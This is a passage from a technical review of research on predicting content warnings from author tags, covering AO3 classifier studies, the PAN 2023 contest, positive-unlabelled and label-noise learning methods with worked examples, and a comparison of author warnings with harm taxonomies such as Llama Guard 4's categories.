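The same research group had already tried the simpler task of predicting a single warning. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues (2023) used AO3's fixed warning "Graphic Depictions of Violence" and ignored the free-text tags. They drew three samples, one random, one of popular works and one of thoroughly tagged works. Each contained 10,000 works with that warning and 10,000 marked "No Archive Warnings Apply".

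The SVM scored an F1 between 0.86 and 0.89, and Longformer scored about the same or slightly lower. BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa with the same 512-token limit, scored about 0.79. These scores are far above the 0.33 for violence in the 36-label study, although both studies used the same site and covered nearly the same subject.

Three differences probably account for most of the gap. AO3 enforces its fixed warnings but not its free-text tags. The non-violent stories came from authors who declared that none of the four warnings applied, so they were easier to tell apart from violent ones than stories tagged for abuse or kidnapping would be. Finally, half of the test stories were violent.

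That last difference makes the detector look much better than it would on the real site, where Wolska and colleagues put the share of violent works at about 13%. On the random sample, the SVM found 87% of the violent stories and wrongly flagged about 14% of the others. If 130 of 1,000 stories were violent, the same rates would give 113 correct flags and about 123 false alarms, so precision would fall from 0.86 to 0.48 with no change in the model. Wolska and colleagues warn that high precision is crucial in practice because violence is rare.

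An earlier version of the study, a preprint by Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) also called *Trigger Warnings*, shows the effect in real data. It used test sets in which 40% or 20% of the stories were violent, and chose stories whose other tags were typical of violent or non-violent works. On the smaller collection, the SVM's precision fell from 0.77 at 40% to 0.62 at 20%. F1 ranged from 0.585 to 0.798 across all the set-ups.

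The 2023 paper also lists the words that mattered most to the SVM. "Blood" came first in all three samples, followed by words such as "dead", "kill" and "screams", while "kiss" was the strongest sign of a non-violent story. The share of violent works runs from 5% to 30% across popular fandoms, so a model could have learned to recognise fandoms instead of violence. The rankings suggest that the SVM relied little on fandom, since the first word tied to a particular one in the random sample was "hannibal", in 84th place.

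Length may still have helped the SVM. Violent works in the random sample had a median of 6,773 words, and non-violent ones 1,869. The SVM recorded whether each word appeared anywhere in the story, and a long story has more chances to include "blood" at least once. The gap in length was widest among popular works, where the SVM also scored highest.

### The PAN 2023 contest

The 2023 PAN contest opened the task to other research groups. *Overview of PAN 2023* (Bevendorff, Borrego-Obrador and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built with the same tag-mapping method but a different list of labels. The organisers took the list from two guidelines, Reading's and Michigan's, and split combined entries such as "animal cruelty or animal death" into two. This gave 35 labels, of which they dropped the three rarest.

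They also filtered more strictly, requiring each work to have at least 1,000 reads, at least 10 kudos and no more than 6,000 words, partly to limit computation. They again left out works without warnings, so this test also cannot measure false alarms on such works.

Pornography dominates this dataset even more. *FoSIL at PAN'23* (Felser, Demus and colleagues, 2023), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports the label on 238,075 of the 307,102 training works, or 78%. Sexual assault came next with 31,320, and the rarest label, animal cruelty, had 150. A program that labelled every story only "pornography" would be right 78% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.03, so the organisers ranked entries by macro-F1.

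Six teams entered:

| Approach | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa on overlapping 200-word passages, then a second network that reads them in order | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa on the first and last passages only | 0.350 | 0.75 |
| *Organisers' XGBoost baseline* | 0.301 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa on every passage, then a majority vote | 0.228 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a separate model for pornography | 0.225 | 0.62 |
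| Topic and word features, with a heavy penalty for misses | 0.161 | 0.40 |
| A network that reads word by word | 0.048 | 0.63 |

Only two teams beat the organisers' baseline. Both used RoBERTa, which had lost to XGBoost in the earlier study, but here the stories were shorter and both teams worked around its 512-token limit. The runner-up's model used about 500 words from each end of a story, roughly half of a typical work in this dataset, and did as well as the winner's, which used the full text. Much of what predicts an author's tags may therefore be spread through the story, in its genre and tone, so a classifier may not need to find the scene that prompted the warning.

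The majority vote suited the task badly. In training, each passage received all the labels of its story, so a quiet conversation in a violent story counted as violence. In testing, a story received a label only if the classifier assigned it to more than half of the passages, although an author may add a warning because of a single scene. The higher-ranked voting system had a micro-precision of 0.43, so most of the warnings it assigned were not among the authors' tags.

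To raise recall, Felser and colleagues penalized missed labels much more heavily than false alarms during training. Their system reached a macro-recall of 0.63, the highest in the contest, but its macro-precision was 0.11. When they halved the extra weight on every label except pornography, micro-F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.54, but the number of labels the system never predicted on the validation data also rose, from 5 to 13.

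### Newer results

All of these models are old by current standards. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) now has the best published result on the PAN data. The system treats a story as a bag of passages and assumes that the story deserves a warning if at least one passage does. This matches how authors warn more closely than a majority vote does.

During training, the system scores every 256-token passage for each of the 32 labels. It keeps only the highest-scoring passage for each label and learns from these passages. Memory use therefore depends on the number of labels and hardly on the length of the story. The system can also show a user which passage led to the warning.

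The approach depends heavily on authors tagging every warning that applies. If an author leaves the violence tag off a violent story, the system learns that the story's most violent passage is not violent.

Cadigan and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.37 and a micro-F1 of 0.75, against 0.352 and 0.74 for the contest winner, a small gain for three years. The system's results on single passages may be more interesting. Although it was trained only on whole-story tags, its labels matched those of human annotators on 71% of test passages covering seven warnings, compared with 75% for the general-purpose language model Mixtral 8x7B. The team did not check whether the stories containing those passages were in the training data.

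MIL-BERT still uses RoBERTa, a model from 2019. Nobody seems to have published a score for a current large language model on the PAN stories. The nearest comparison is Wiegmann and colleagues' 2024 study of short passages, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an accuracy of about 0.7 on one test set, but the labels came from annotators rather than authors. A current model can read 6,000 words at once, so the stories would not need to be truncated, and it would surely recognise a description of racism more reliably than a classifier based on word counts. Unpredictable tagging by authors would still limit its score, because a model that found every racist remark in the test set would lose points for each one that the author had not tagged.

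*TWEDDIT* (Bandela, Parthasarathy and Garg, 2026) adapts the fan fiction labels to 5,000 Reddit posts in which people describe abortion, miscarriage or sexual violence. By the researchers' count, only 5.3% of posters had added a warning, so there were few author-applied labels to learn from. The researchers kept the seven broad groups from the 2023 study, rewrote the definitions to suit their subjects, and had GPT-4o-mini label most of the posts. Two of them labelled the first 500 and then checked the model's less confident answers.

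The Longformer trained on fan fiction had a macro-F1 of 0.37 on these posts, while the best model trained on the Reddit data reached 0.76. Bandela and colleagues conclude that the fan fiction model may not generalise to Reddit. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Longformer was the weakest of the four original models and had scored only 0.43 on fan fiction with the same seven groups. Its score fell by about 0.06 on Reddit, so most of the gap to 0.76 must have other causes. The labels may be one of them, since labels from annotators who apply a written definition to every post should be easier to predict than tags that authors each apply as they see fit. But the Reddit posts also cover a much narrower range of subjects, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels matter.

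### Reuse in recommendation research

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) presents two datasets for studying whether recommendation systems, which predict what a user will like, push people towards distressing material. The first combines 306,111 AO3 works and their labels from the 2023 study with 45.9 million kudos from 1.3 million users. The second covers 32,604 films and combines 22.9 million ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation service, with data from Does the Dog Die?, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains any of 137 upsetting things.

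Kovacs and colleagues treat missing information differently in the two halves of the dataset. For films, they record a "Clear Yes" or "Clear No" when at least 75% of the votes agree, and keep separate categories for split votes and no votes. Nobody had voted on 79% of the combinations of film and warning, so these count as neither a yes nor a no. For fan fiction, they count the absence of a tag as a "Clear No", which applies to about 95% of the combinations of story and warning, or more than 10 million entries.

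The team then measured amplification, which compares the share of a user's recommendations that have a given warning with the share in the user's own history. They tested 1,000 users per dataset, with 100 recommendations for each user. On both datasets, the personalised system amplified warnings less than random or popularity-based recommendations did. On AO3, random recommendations amplified them most.

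Kovacs and colleagues present the labels as a way to measure one form of harm to users, and stress that people should be free to choose the labelled content. Their own figures show that the labels are only loosely connected with harm. Of the 1,000 AO3 users, 72.6% leaned towards works labelled as pornography, and those works also received more kudos on average. The tag probably helped many of these readers find the stories. A system that recommended more such works would score badly on this measure while giving them what they wanted.

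### What the scores measure

Like the contest, the 2023 study treated authors' tags as the correct answers. Wiegmann and colleagues explain why in the appendix, where they list ways tags can go wrong, including thoughtless use and differing interpretations, but assume that "the authors still know best how to tag their own works". A high F1 therefore means that a model can predict how authors tag, including their habits and omissions.

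None of these experiments used readers' reports of how a story had affected them. Readers' reactions can depend on things that no list of warnings covers. Wolska and colleagues give the example of someone badly injured by lightning, who may be distressed by a thunderstorm in an otherwise happy story. A model that reproduced every tag in the test set could still fail to warn that reader.

F1 also penalises a missed warning and an unnecessary one equally, although both Wiegmann and colleagues and the contest organisers argue that a missed warning does more harm. A reader who wants to avoid one subject would care most about recall for that subject. Averaged over the 36 labels, XGBoost's recall was 0.25, so even the best model in the 2023 study would typically have caught only one in four of the stories whose authors had warned about a given subject.

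## Missing and inconsistent labels

A recall of one in four is calculated by treating every difference between the model and an author as the model's mistake. Some differences are the author's mistakes, and others come from how researchers turned the author's label into training data.

### How author labels go wrong

Some content is unlabeled because the author forgot to label it, thought it too minor, or left the job to an automatic system. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, uses the tags on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as labels. It hypothesizes that people leave out a secondary topic more often than they add an irrelevant one. Someone asking about PhD applications may mention Europe without tagging it, but few people write only about baseball and tag the post "Formula 1". The paper doesn't count how often either error occurs, but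 the same habit would explain why an AO3 author might tag a murder and forget to tag a dog's death.

In the AO3 dataset that Wiegmann and colleagues built in 2023, most warnings typically come from a single tag, so if an author forgets that tag, the work is labeled as not having the warning. The team also knowingly accepted some errors by keeping works with up to 10% unclassified tags, because this nearly doubled the number of works with rare warnings and added only about 70,000 works overall.

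Other marks have nothing to do with harm, such as the Mastodon warnings on posts about food and film endings, so harmless posts end up among the positive examples.

A correct label on a long work can still mislead a classifier. In the PAN contest, for example, systems were trained to treat the quiet passages of violent stories as examples of violence.

Authors also have different thresholds for adding a warning, though each may apply their own consistently. Researchers therefore can't count labeling errors until they define the harm. If they count slaps as violence, an author who warns only about torture has left out warnings, but if they don't, an author who warns about slaps has added surplus ones.

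### A perfect detector with a poor score

Suppose a site has 1,000 posts, 200 of which are violent under the researchers' definition. Authors have put warnings on 100 of the violent posts and 10 others. A perfect detector flags exactly the 200 violent posts. Measured against the authors' labels, its precision is 100/200 = 0.50, its recall is 100/110 = 0.91, and its F1 is 0.65.

A second model that reproduced the authors' marks would have an F1 of 1.00, although it would miss half the violence and flag ten harmless posts.

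Missing marks also affect training. At best, a model trained on these labels learns how likely a post is to be marked, which is 0.5 for a violent post and 10/800, or about 0.01, for a harmless one. If authors had marked only 80 of the violent posts, the model would output 0.4 for even the clearest violence, so it would flag nothing at the usual threshold of 0.5.

### Do tagged stories contain the expected words?

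Researchers don't have to read the stories to check whether AO3 tags carry information. In *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, a master's thesis at Leipzig University, Heineking (2024) looked for the vocabulary of abuse in nearly 3 million chapters that their authors had tagged for some form of abuse.

Heineking sorted 5,654 abuse tags by hand to find those for emotional, physical and sexual abuse, then listed the words expected in each category, starting from official information pages on the signs of abuse and adding synonyms from a thesaurus and GPT-4. For each word, Heineking ranked the chapters by how often it appeared and used a statistical test to check whether chapters tagged for that category ranked higher than the rest, correcting the results for the large number of words tested.

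| Category | Tagged chapters | Expected words that appeared | Significantly more frequent | Significantly less frequent | Average increase in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional abuse | 49,989 | 343 | 190 (55%) | 1 | 20% |
| Physical abuse | 125,408 | 346 | 130 (38%) | 20 | 9% |
| Sexual abuse | 107,433 | 232 | 124 (53%) | 7 | 22% |

The tags are not random. The verb "rape" was about three times as frequent in chapters tagged for sexual abuse as in the others, and "gaslighting" was about 15 times as frequent in those tagged for emotional abuse. But the average increases in the last column, which convert Heineking's mean log ratios into percentages, are modest. With this many chapters, a statistical test can detect very small differences.

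The words in a text are also an imperfect sign of what happens in it. Heineking notes that a character who uses the word "gaslighting" is talking about the behaviour, and that someone who does it probably won't name it. AO3 authors tag whole works, so some of the tagged chapters probably contained no abuse, which would have made the differences smaller.

Many tags have a qualifier, such as "mention of" or "graphic", and Heineking tested 13 kinds. Only three had a consistent effect on the expected vocabulary across all three categories:

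- "Mention" lowered its frequency, as one would expect.
- "Graphic" raised it, although only three chapters had a tag for graphic emotional abuse.
- An explicit "TW" or "warning" lowered it, which Heineking had not expected.

Heineking suggests that some authors write "TW" to separate a warning from tags about characters and relationships, not to mark the content as especially intense. The qualifier "a lot of" made no significant difference where Heineking could test it, but only 37 chapters used it for emotional abuse and 85 for physical abuse. Most of the other qualifiers were too rare in at least one category to judge.

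The 2023 pipeline discards these qualifiers. Removing the "mention" tags would be easy but would help only a little, because they cover 5,246 of the 107,433 chapters tagged for sexual abuse, or about 5%.

We can't learn much from this about untagged works that contain abuse. The comparison group consisted of chapters with other abuse tags, so Heineking never looked at stories without one. If half of all authors who wrote about beatings left the tag off, the word "bruise" would still be more common in the tagged stories than in the comparison group, and the test result would be much the same.

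Heineking concludes that readers can use the abuse tags both to find works and to avoid them. The test supports the first use better, because someone trying to avoid abuse also needs to know whether untagged stories contain it.

### Treating unmarked posts as unknown

If the marks are mostly right and the gaps are the problem, a natural response is to stop treating an unmarked post as harmless. Positive-unlabelled learning trains on items that someone has marked as positive and on others that may be either positive or negative. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave a simple correction that needs two assumptions. Nobody marks a harmless post, and every violent post is equally likely to get a mark. Call that probability *c*. For a post with content *x*:

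P(marked | *x*) = P(violent and marked | *x*)

= P(violent | *x*) × P(marked | violent, *x*)

= P(violent | *x*) × *c*

Dividing by *c* gives P(violent | *x*) = P(marked | *x*) / *c*, so a developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict the marks and divide its output by *c*. Without the ten stray marks, the 1,000-post example fits these assumptions, with *c* = 100/200 = 0.5. Dividing by *c* then changes the model's output for a clearly violent post from 0.5 to 1.

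In practice *c* is unknown, so Elkan and Noto recommend estimating it by averaging the model's output over marked posts held out of training. If a post is certainly violent, P(violent | *x*) is 1 and the output should equal *c*, so the estimate depends on marked posts being clear cases. In a simulation where 20% of the positive items were labeled, they estimated *c* as 0.193 from 20 held-out examples.

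The division makes the probabilities more accurate and shows where to put the threshold. It doesn't change the order in which the model ranks posts, so a violent post ranked below a recipe stays below it.

### Two communities

The assumption of equal marking fails if communities have different marking habits, as Mastodon servers do. Suppose two communities have 100 violent posts each, and authors mark 90 in the first and 10 in the second. Overall they mark 100 of 200, so *c* is again 0.5.

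A model can often tell which community a post comes from, because each has its own slang and favourite subjects. If it learns the marking habits exactly, its output for a violent post is 0.9 in the first community and 0.1 in the second. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.8, which is impossible as a probability, and 0.2, which is low enough that a plainly violent post would pass as harmless.

This also distorts the ranking. An ambiguous post in the first community, with a 30% chance of being violent, has a 27% chance of being marked and a corrected score of 0.54. It ranks well above a post in the second community that is certainly violent.

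These figures use the true overall value of *c*, which a developer wouldn't know. Elkan and Noto's recommended estimate does worse here, and so does an alternative they describe, the highest output on any post:

| Value used for *c* | Score in first community | Score in second community | Implied number of violent posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average, 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Average output on marked posts, 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 122 |
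| Highest output, 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 111 |

Most marked posts come from the community that marks almost everything, so an average over marked posts mainly reflects that community. A score above 1 at least lets the developer see that an assumption has failed. If *c* is set to the highest output, no score exceeds 1, but the results are just as wrong.

Deleting the server's name from the data helps only if nothing else in the text reveals it.

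### Letting the propensity vary

Labelling propensity is the probability that an author marks an item, given that it contains the content in question. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replaced the constant *c* with a propensity *e*(*x*) that can depend on the item. A marked post with propensity *e* then counts as 1/*e* violent posts. Each of the 90 marked posts in the first community counts as 1.11 posts, and each of the 10 in the second counts as 10, which gives the correct total of 100 in each community.

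The unmarked violent posts are still in the data as harmless examples. The method cancels them by adding a copy of each marked post, labeled harmless, with the negative weight 1 − 1/*e*. This weight is −9 for a post from the second community, which offsets the nine unmarked violent posts.

With the true propensities, the average penalty in training is correct, but it depends heavily on a few posts. If one of the ten marked posts in the second community is really a joke, the method treats it as ten violent posts.

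Nobody can recover the propensities from the marks alone. If each post could have its own propensity, an unmarked post might be harmless, or it might be violent but written by someone who rarely marks anything. Bekker and colleagues therefore require the propensity to depend on fewer features than the classifier uses. For example, it could depend on the server, while the classifier reads the whole text.

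The simplest version divides the data by server and estimates a separate *c* for each. The developer must still make another assumption, such as that some kinds of post are always violent. Dividing the data from 50 servers further by four kinds of media and two age bands for accounts makes 400 groups, many of them nearly empty.

Treating each author as a group is even harder because most people in the 2023 Mastodon sample had flagged nothing, and their data look the same whether they never post sensitive material or never mark it.

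Bekker and colleagues also train two models together, one for the content and one for the propensity, to avoid splitting the data. The method starts by treating unmarked posts as harmless, then uses both models to estimate how likely each unmarked post is to be violent, retrains the models on those estimates, and repeats. For example, if the content model gives a post an 80% chance of being violent and authors mark half of violent posts like it, the chance that the post is violent if unmarked is (0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.67. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) also estimates the two together, and reports results as good as or better than earlier methods on 20 datasets.

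Underestimating a propensity is especially harmful. If the true value is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.05, ten marked posts count as 200 violent ones instead of 100. In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by making the weights add up to 1, which cancels out an error that halves every propensity. They added their weights to four existing methods and tested them on data with unevenly labelled positives. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, F1 rose by 1 to 8 percentage points. On data about Alzheimer's disease, two of the four methods improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The method assumes that the overall share of positive items is known, which it usually isn't for violence on a social network.

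Another option is to collect more information. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) adds confidence data and uses the relation *e*(*x*) = P(marked | *x*) / P(positive | *x*), where *e*(*x*) is the propensity. If annotators estimate that a certain kind of post has an 80% chance of being violent, and authors mark 20% of such posts, the propensity is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) proposes a different assumption about how people label, on the grounds that existing methods either need estimated propensities or assume too much.

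Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, ran what they describe as the first systematic benchmark of these algorithms. No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well. Many published methods had relied on a validation set with known negatives to choose their settings, even though positive-unlabeled learning is meant for cases where none are available. The researchers point out that a developer who has some true negatives can get much better results by using them for ordinary supervised training.

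Some algorithms in the benchmark assume that the unlabelled pool has the same share of positives as the whole site. Author labels break this assumption because marking a post removes it from the pool. In the 1,000-post example without the stray marks, 20% of all posts are violent, but only 11% of the unmarked posts are (100 of 900). The algorithms that made this assumption did worse on data with this kind of mismatch unless the team adjusted them.

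### Correcting errors in both directions

The ten stray marks in the first example break the rule that nobody marks a harmless post. A class-conditional noise model allows for them. Let *a* be the share of violent posts without a mark and *b* the share of harmless posts with one. Then:

P(marked | *x*) = (1 − *a*) × P(violent | *x*) + *b* × (1 − P(violent | *x*))

P(violent | *x*) = (P(marked | *x*) − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

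In the example, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.0125, so a model output of 0.5 becomes 1 and an output of 0.0125 becomes 0. Setting *b* to zero gives Elkan and Noto's formula again, with *c* = 1 − *a*.

The model assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every post in a class, whatever its content and whoever wrote it. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) also states the usual condition that the two rates sum to less than 1. Author labels could violate even this condition. If racists marked 2% of their abuse while other people marked 5% of everything else, *a* + *b* would be 0.98 + 0.05 = 1.03, and a mark would be weak evidence that a post was not racist abuse.

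Confident learning uses the same assumption to find individual labels that are probably wrong. It works roughly like this:

1. Train the classifier several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that every post gets a score from a model that has not trained on it.
2. Average the scores of the marked posts for "marked", and those of the unmarked posts for "unmarked". These averages are the two thresholds.
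3. Look for unmarked posts that reach the "marked" threshold, and marked posts that reach the "unmarked" one.
4. Use the counts to estimate the error rates, then remove or recheck the suspicious posts.

In the 1,000-post example, a model that had learned the marking rates exactly would give thresholds of 0.46 for "marked" and 0.93 for "unmarked". All 100 unmarked violent posts score 0.5 for "marked", so the method finds them. It also finds the ten stray marks, which score 0.99 for "unmarked". A real model would make more mistakes, but the method is sound in principle when marking is even.

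In the two communities, the threshold for "marked" is 0.82. The method finds the ten unmarked violent posts in the first community, where the labels were already good, because they score 0.9. It misses all 90 in the second community because they score 0.1.

The method also needs reasonable probabilities from the classifier. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that the search works better with a calibrated model, one whose predictions scored 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.

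### When the noise depends on the content

Evidence is mixed on how much the simple assumption hurts performance. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), which deals with tables of error rates like *a* and *b*, defends the assumption as standard and effective in practice, even where the noise may vary between items. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate such tables did much worse when errors depended on the image than when they were random. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) objects more generally that the simple models ignore the properties of individual examples.

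Author labels almost certainly have content-dependent errors, since an author is more likely to mark a massacre than a shove.

In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested whether better estimates of the error rates would solve the problem by giving a method called forward correction the true rates. Forward correction converts the model's probabilities for the content into probabilities for the label. If the model gives a post a probability of nearly 1 of being violent, and authors mark half of such posts, the predicted probability of a mark is about 0.5, and the penalty when the mark is missing is small.

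With enough data, the correction should produce the best possible classifier. But in experiments on images, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued, until the method did no better than no correction. Feng and colleagues explain that a large network eventually memorises every item's label, including the wrong ones, and the correction doesn't prevent this. They also say that error rates that depend on an item's content generally can't be recovered without strong assumptions.

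A developer could stop training near the peak, but would need some correct labels to see where the peak is.

### A small random audit

Checking a few hundred posts by hand can provide much of the information these methods otherwise have to assume. Suppose a site has 100,000 posts in the same proportions as the first example, so 11,000 are marked and 89,000 are not. Annotators apply the researchers' definition of violence to a random sample of 100 marked posts and another of 500 unmarked posts. They find 91 violent posts in the marked sample and 56 in the unmarked one.

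Scaled up to all posts, the audit rates give about 10,000 marked violent posts (91% of 11,000) and about 10,000 unmarked ones (11.2% of 89,000), so the propensity is about 10,000/20,000 = 0.5. The audit also shows that about 9% of marks are on harmless posts and that about a fifth of all posts are violent. Many positive-unlabelled methods need the share of violent posts as an input.

Sampling error gives the propensity a 95% range of roughly 0.44 to 0.56. Checking 600 posts chosen at random from the whole site would widen the range to about 0.41 to 0.59, because fewer of the checks would go to the posts that narrow it most. The work takes about 16 hours with three votes per post, at the pace of the annotators in the 2024 fan fiction study.

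The marks cannot replace this work. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even if errors don't depend on content, the error rates can't be worked out from noisy labels without further assumptions. For example, 100 marks could result from authors marking all of 100 violent posts or only a tenth of 1,000.

The sample has to be random. If annotators check only posts that readers reported or a classifier flagged, they will miss the violence in other posts, and the estimated propensity will be too high.

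A single audit of the whole site would still give only an average. For the two communities that average would be 0.5, which again produces scores of 1.8 and 0.2. Auditing each community separately would give about 0.9 and 0.1, and dividing by those figures gives a score of 1 in both. Separate audits are feasible for two communities but hardly for thousands of servers, and they are out of the question for individual authors. Audits also require many checks when the content is rare. If only one unmarked post in 200 is violent, checking 500 unmarked posts will turn up two or three violent ones.

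### Why test sets need independent labels

Developers can train on noisy labels and still get a useful model, but if they test on the same kind of labels they may choose the wrong one. In the two communities, compare a perfect detector with a classifier that finds all the violence in the first community and none in the second:

| Classifier | F1 against the authors' marks | F1 against correct labels |
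|---|---|---|
| Flags all 200 violent posts | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Flags only the 100 in the first community | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If a community's authors don't label their harmful content, a classifier that never flags that content scores much higher against the authors' labels than one that flags it correctly. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it would lack the same labels.

Missing tags are a problem for the AO3 experiments, which tested models against authors' tags. Some of XGBoost's apparent false positives may have been works that should have carried the warning but weren't tagged, so the model's true precision could be higher than the reported 0.72. Its true recall could be higher or lower than the reported 0.40, depending on whether it detected untagged cases at a higher or lower rate than tagged ones.

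The audited posts can also serve as a test set if the developer keeps them out of training. The developer then needs to weight each result, because annotators checked posts with and without a mark at different rates. In the example, each audited post represents 110 posts on the site if it has a mark and 178 if it doesn't.

For fan fiction, the closest thing to an independent test set is the short passages that annotators labelled for the 2024 study. The researchers chose these passages by keyword search, as Heineking describes. The passages can be used to test whether a model recognises a racist insult, but not to estimate how often authors leave one untagged.

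## Author labels compared with harm taxonomies

Authors and researchers often want to label different things. A novelist who warns for racism is telling readers what happens in the book, while a moderator who files a post under racism has decided that its author attacked somebody. The corrections for label noise assume that both want to label the same thing and that authors sometimes get it wrong, so filling in missing warnings would not make the novelist's label equivalent to the moderator's.

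### What each system classifies

Warnings mostly name a subject in a work that might upset a reader. In Wiegmann and colleagues' 2023 list of 36 labels, the general medical label covers cancer and *childbirth* covers any pregnancy, so a label doesn't imply wrongdoing.

Harm taxonomies mostly name an act, the intent behind it or its consequences. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) defines 13 types of online abuse, drawing on the rules of six large platforms, a United Nations treaty, and advice from civil society groups and health organisations. Doxing, for example, means releasing someone's private information to harm them, so posting a home address can be doxing unless it is the poster's own.

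Taxonomies for AI safety deal largely with what a chatbot might help someone do. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes 14 categories for Llama Guard 4, a model that checks messages to and from a chatbot. One category, Violent Crimes, covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" crimes such as murder and kidnapping. A murder scene in a story usually does none of these, but its author may well add a content warning for it.

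NVIDIA's model page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* attributes these categories to MLCommons, an industry consortium, except for an added one covering abuse of code interpreters. *AILuminate* lists the 12 hazard categories in MLCommons' own benchmark for AI systems. They are nearly the same as Meta's, except that elections fall under specialised advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark evaluates one response at a time, so it leaves out hazards that develop over a longer conversation.

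The systems also differ in what happens after a text gets a label. A warning lets a reader decide whether to continue. A moderator's label may lead the platform to delete the post or call the police, and a developer can use Llama Guard's output to block a chatbot's answer. Banko and colleagues tried to separate behaviours that call for different responses. For instance, most countries require platforms to report child sexual abuse material, whereas an insult that uses a sexual word is unlikely to have legal consequences.

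Both kinds of system include intent, but they differ in whose intent it is. Wiegmann and colleagues also sorted their labels by whether someone in the work intends to harm someone else, such as the kidnapper in a kidnapping story. In a threat of violence as Banko and colleagues define it, the intent is that of the person who wrote the post.

### The categories side by side

The table below pairs each of the 36 labels with the nearest categories elsewhere. A pairing means only that the subjects overlap. The pairings with Bluesky's self-labels apply mainly to images.

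| Labels based on AO3 tags | Bluesky self-labels | Banko and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, kidnapping, death, collective violence, other aggression | `graphic-media` | Threat of Violence; Extremism, Terrorism and Organized Crime | Violent Crimes |
| Abuse, other abuse | None | Insult; Threat of Violence | Violent Crimes |
| Sexual abuse | None | Sexual Aggression | Sex Crimes |
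| Child abuse | None | Child Sexual Abuse Material | Child Exploitation; Violent Crimes |
| Animal abuse | `graphic-media` | None | Violent Crimes |
| Abusive language | None | Insult; Threat of Violence; Identity Attack | Hate |
| Racism, sexism, homophobia, transphobia, ableism, classism, religious discrimination, other discrimination | None | Identity Attack; Identity Misrepresentation | Hate |
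| Body-shaming | None | Insult | None |
| Suicide, self-harm | None | Self-Harm | Self-Harm |
| Dysmorphia (includes eating disorders) | None | Eating Disorder Promotion | Self-Harm |
| Addiction | None | None | Non-Violent Crimes (drug dealing) |
| Pornography, incest, other sexual | `porn`, `sexual`, `nudity` | Adult Sexual Services | Sexual Content |
| Blood and gore | `graphic-media` | None | None |
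| Mental illness, other mental health, medical procedures, other medical | None | None | None |
| Miscarriage, abortion, childbirth, other pregnancy | None | None | None |
| None | None | Doxing | Privacy |
| None | None | Scams | Non-Violent Crimes (fraud) |
| None | None | Misinformation | Elections; Defamation |
| None | None | None | Indiscriminate Weapons; Intellectual Property; Specialized Advice; Code Interpreter Abuse |

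Nine of the 36 author labels have no counterpart in either harm taxonomy, and seven of Llama Guard's 14 categories have no matching author label.

The closest match is between the pornography label and Llama Guard's Sexual Content category. Meta's definition covers erotic descriptions and nude adults whatever the purpose, so it works like a content warning, which flags a subject. The pornography label would be much less useful for finding Sexual Aggression, because Banko and colleagues exclude pornography made with everyone's consent from that category.

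Some author labels match harm categories only loosely, even when the names are similar. The child abuse label covers neglect as well as sexual abuse, so a researcher using it to collect examples of Child Exploitation would also get stories about children left hungry. The AO3 annotators filed all human trafficking under kidnapping, while Meta lists it as a sex crime and Banko and colleagues put it under Adult Sexual Services.

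### One subject, different texts

Even where two categories share a subject, authors may warn about texts that the harm taxonomy was never meant to catch.

| Subject | Text whose author might add a warning | Text that a harm taxonomy covers |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | A story in which classmates call a child a slur | A post demanding the expulsion of an ethnic group |
| Sexual violence | A survivor's account of an assault | A threat to assault a particular person |
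| Suicide | A memoir of an attempt ten years ago | A post announcing a plan |
| Eating disorders | An essay about recovery | A post presenting anorexia as a lifestyle |
| Bombs | A scene in which a bomb destroys a street | Instructions for building a bomb |

Banko and colleagues give annotators lists of "non-examples", which are texts to leave out of a category. These include survivors' accounts of violence, anecdotes about recovery, and reports of what somebody outside the conversation said. The lists also include recollections of self-harm that happened at least 12 months ago, unless the author promotes it. A developer who used racism warnings as labels to train an identity-attack classifier would therefore be using many of the non-examples as positive examples.

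The two kinds of text share some vocabulary. The AO3 annotation guide assigns both the racism label and the abusive language label to a tag for racist slurs, no matter who says them. A classifier trained on those stories could learn the slurs and catch some racist posts. It would also tend to flag posts in which people quote abuse they received, and it might miss a polite post claiming that an ethnic group has low intelligence, which Banko and colleagues count as an identity attack.

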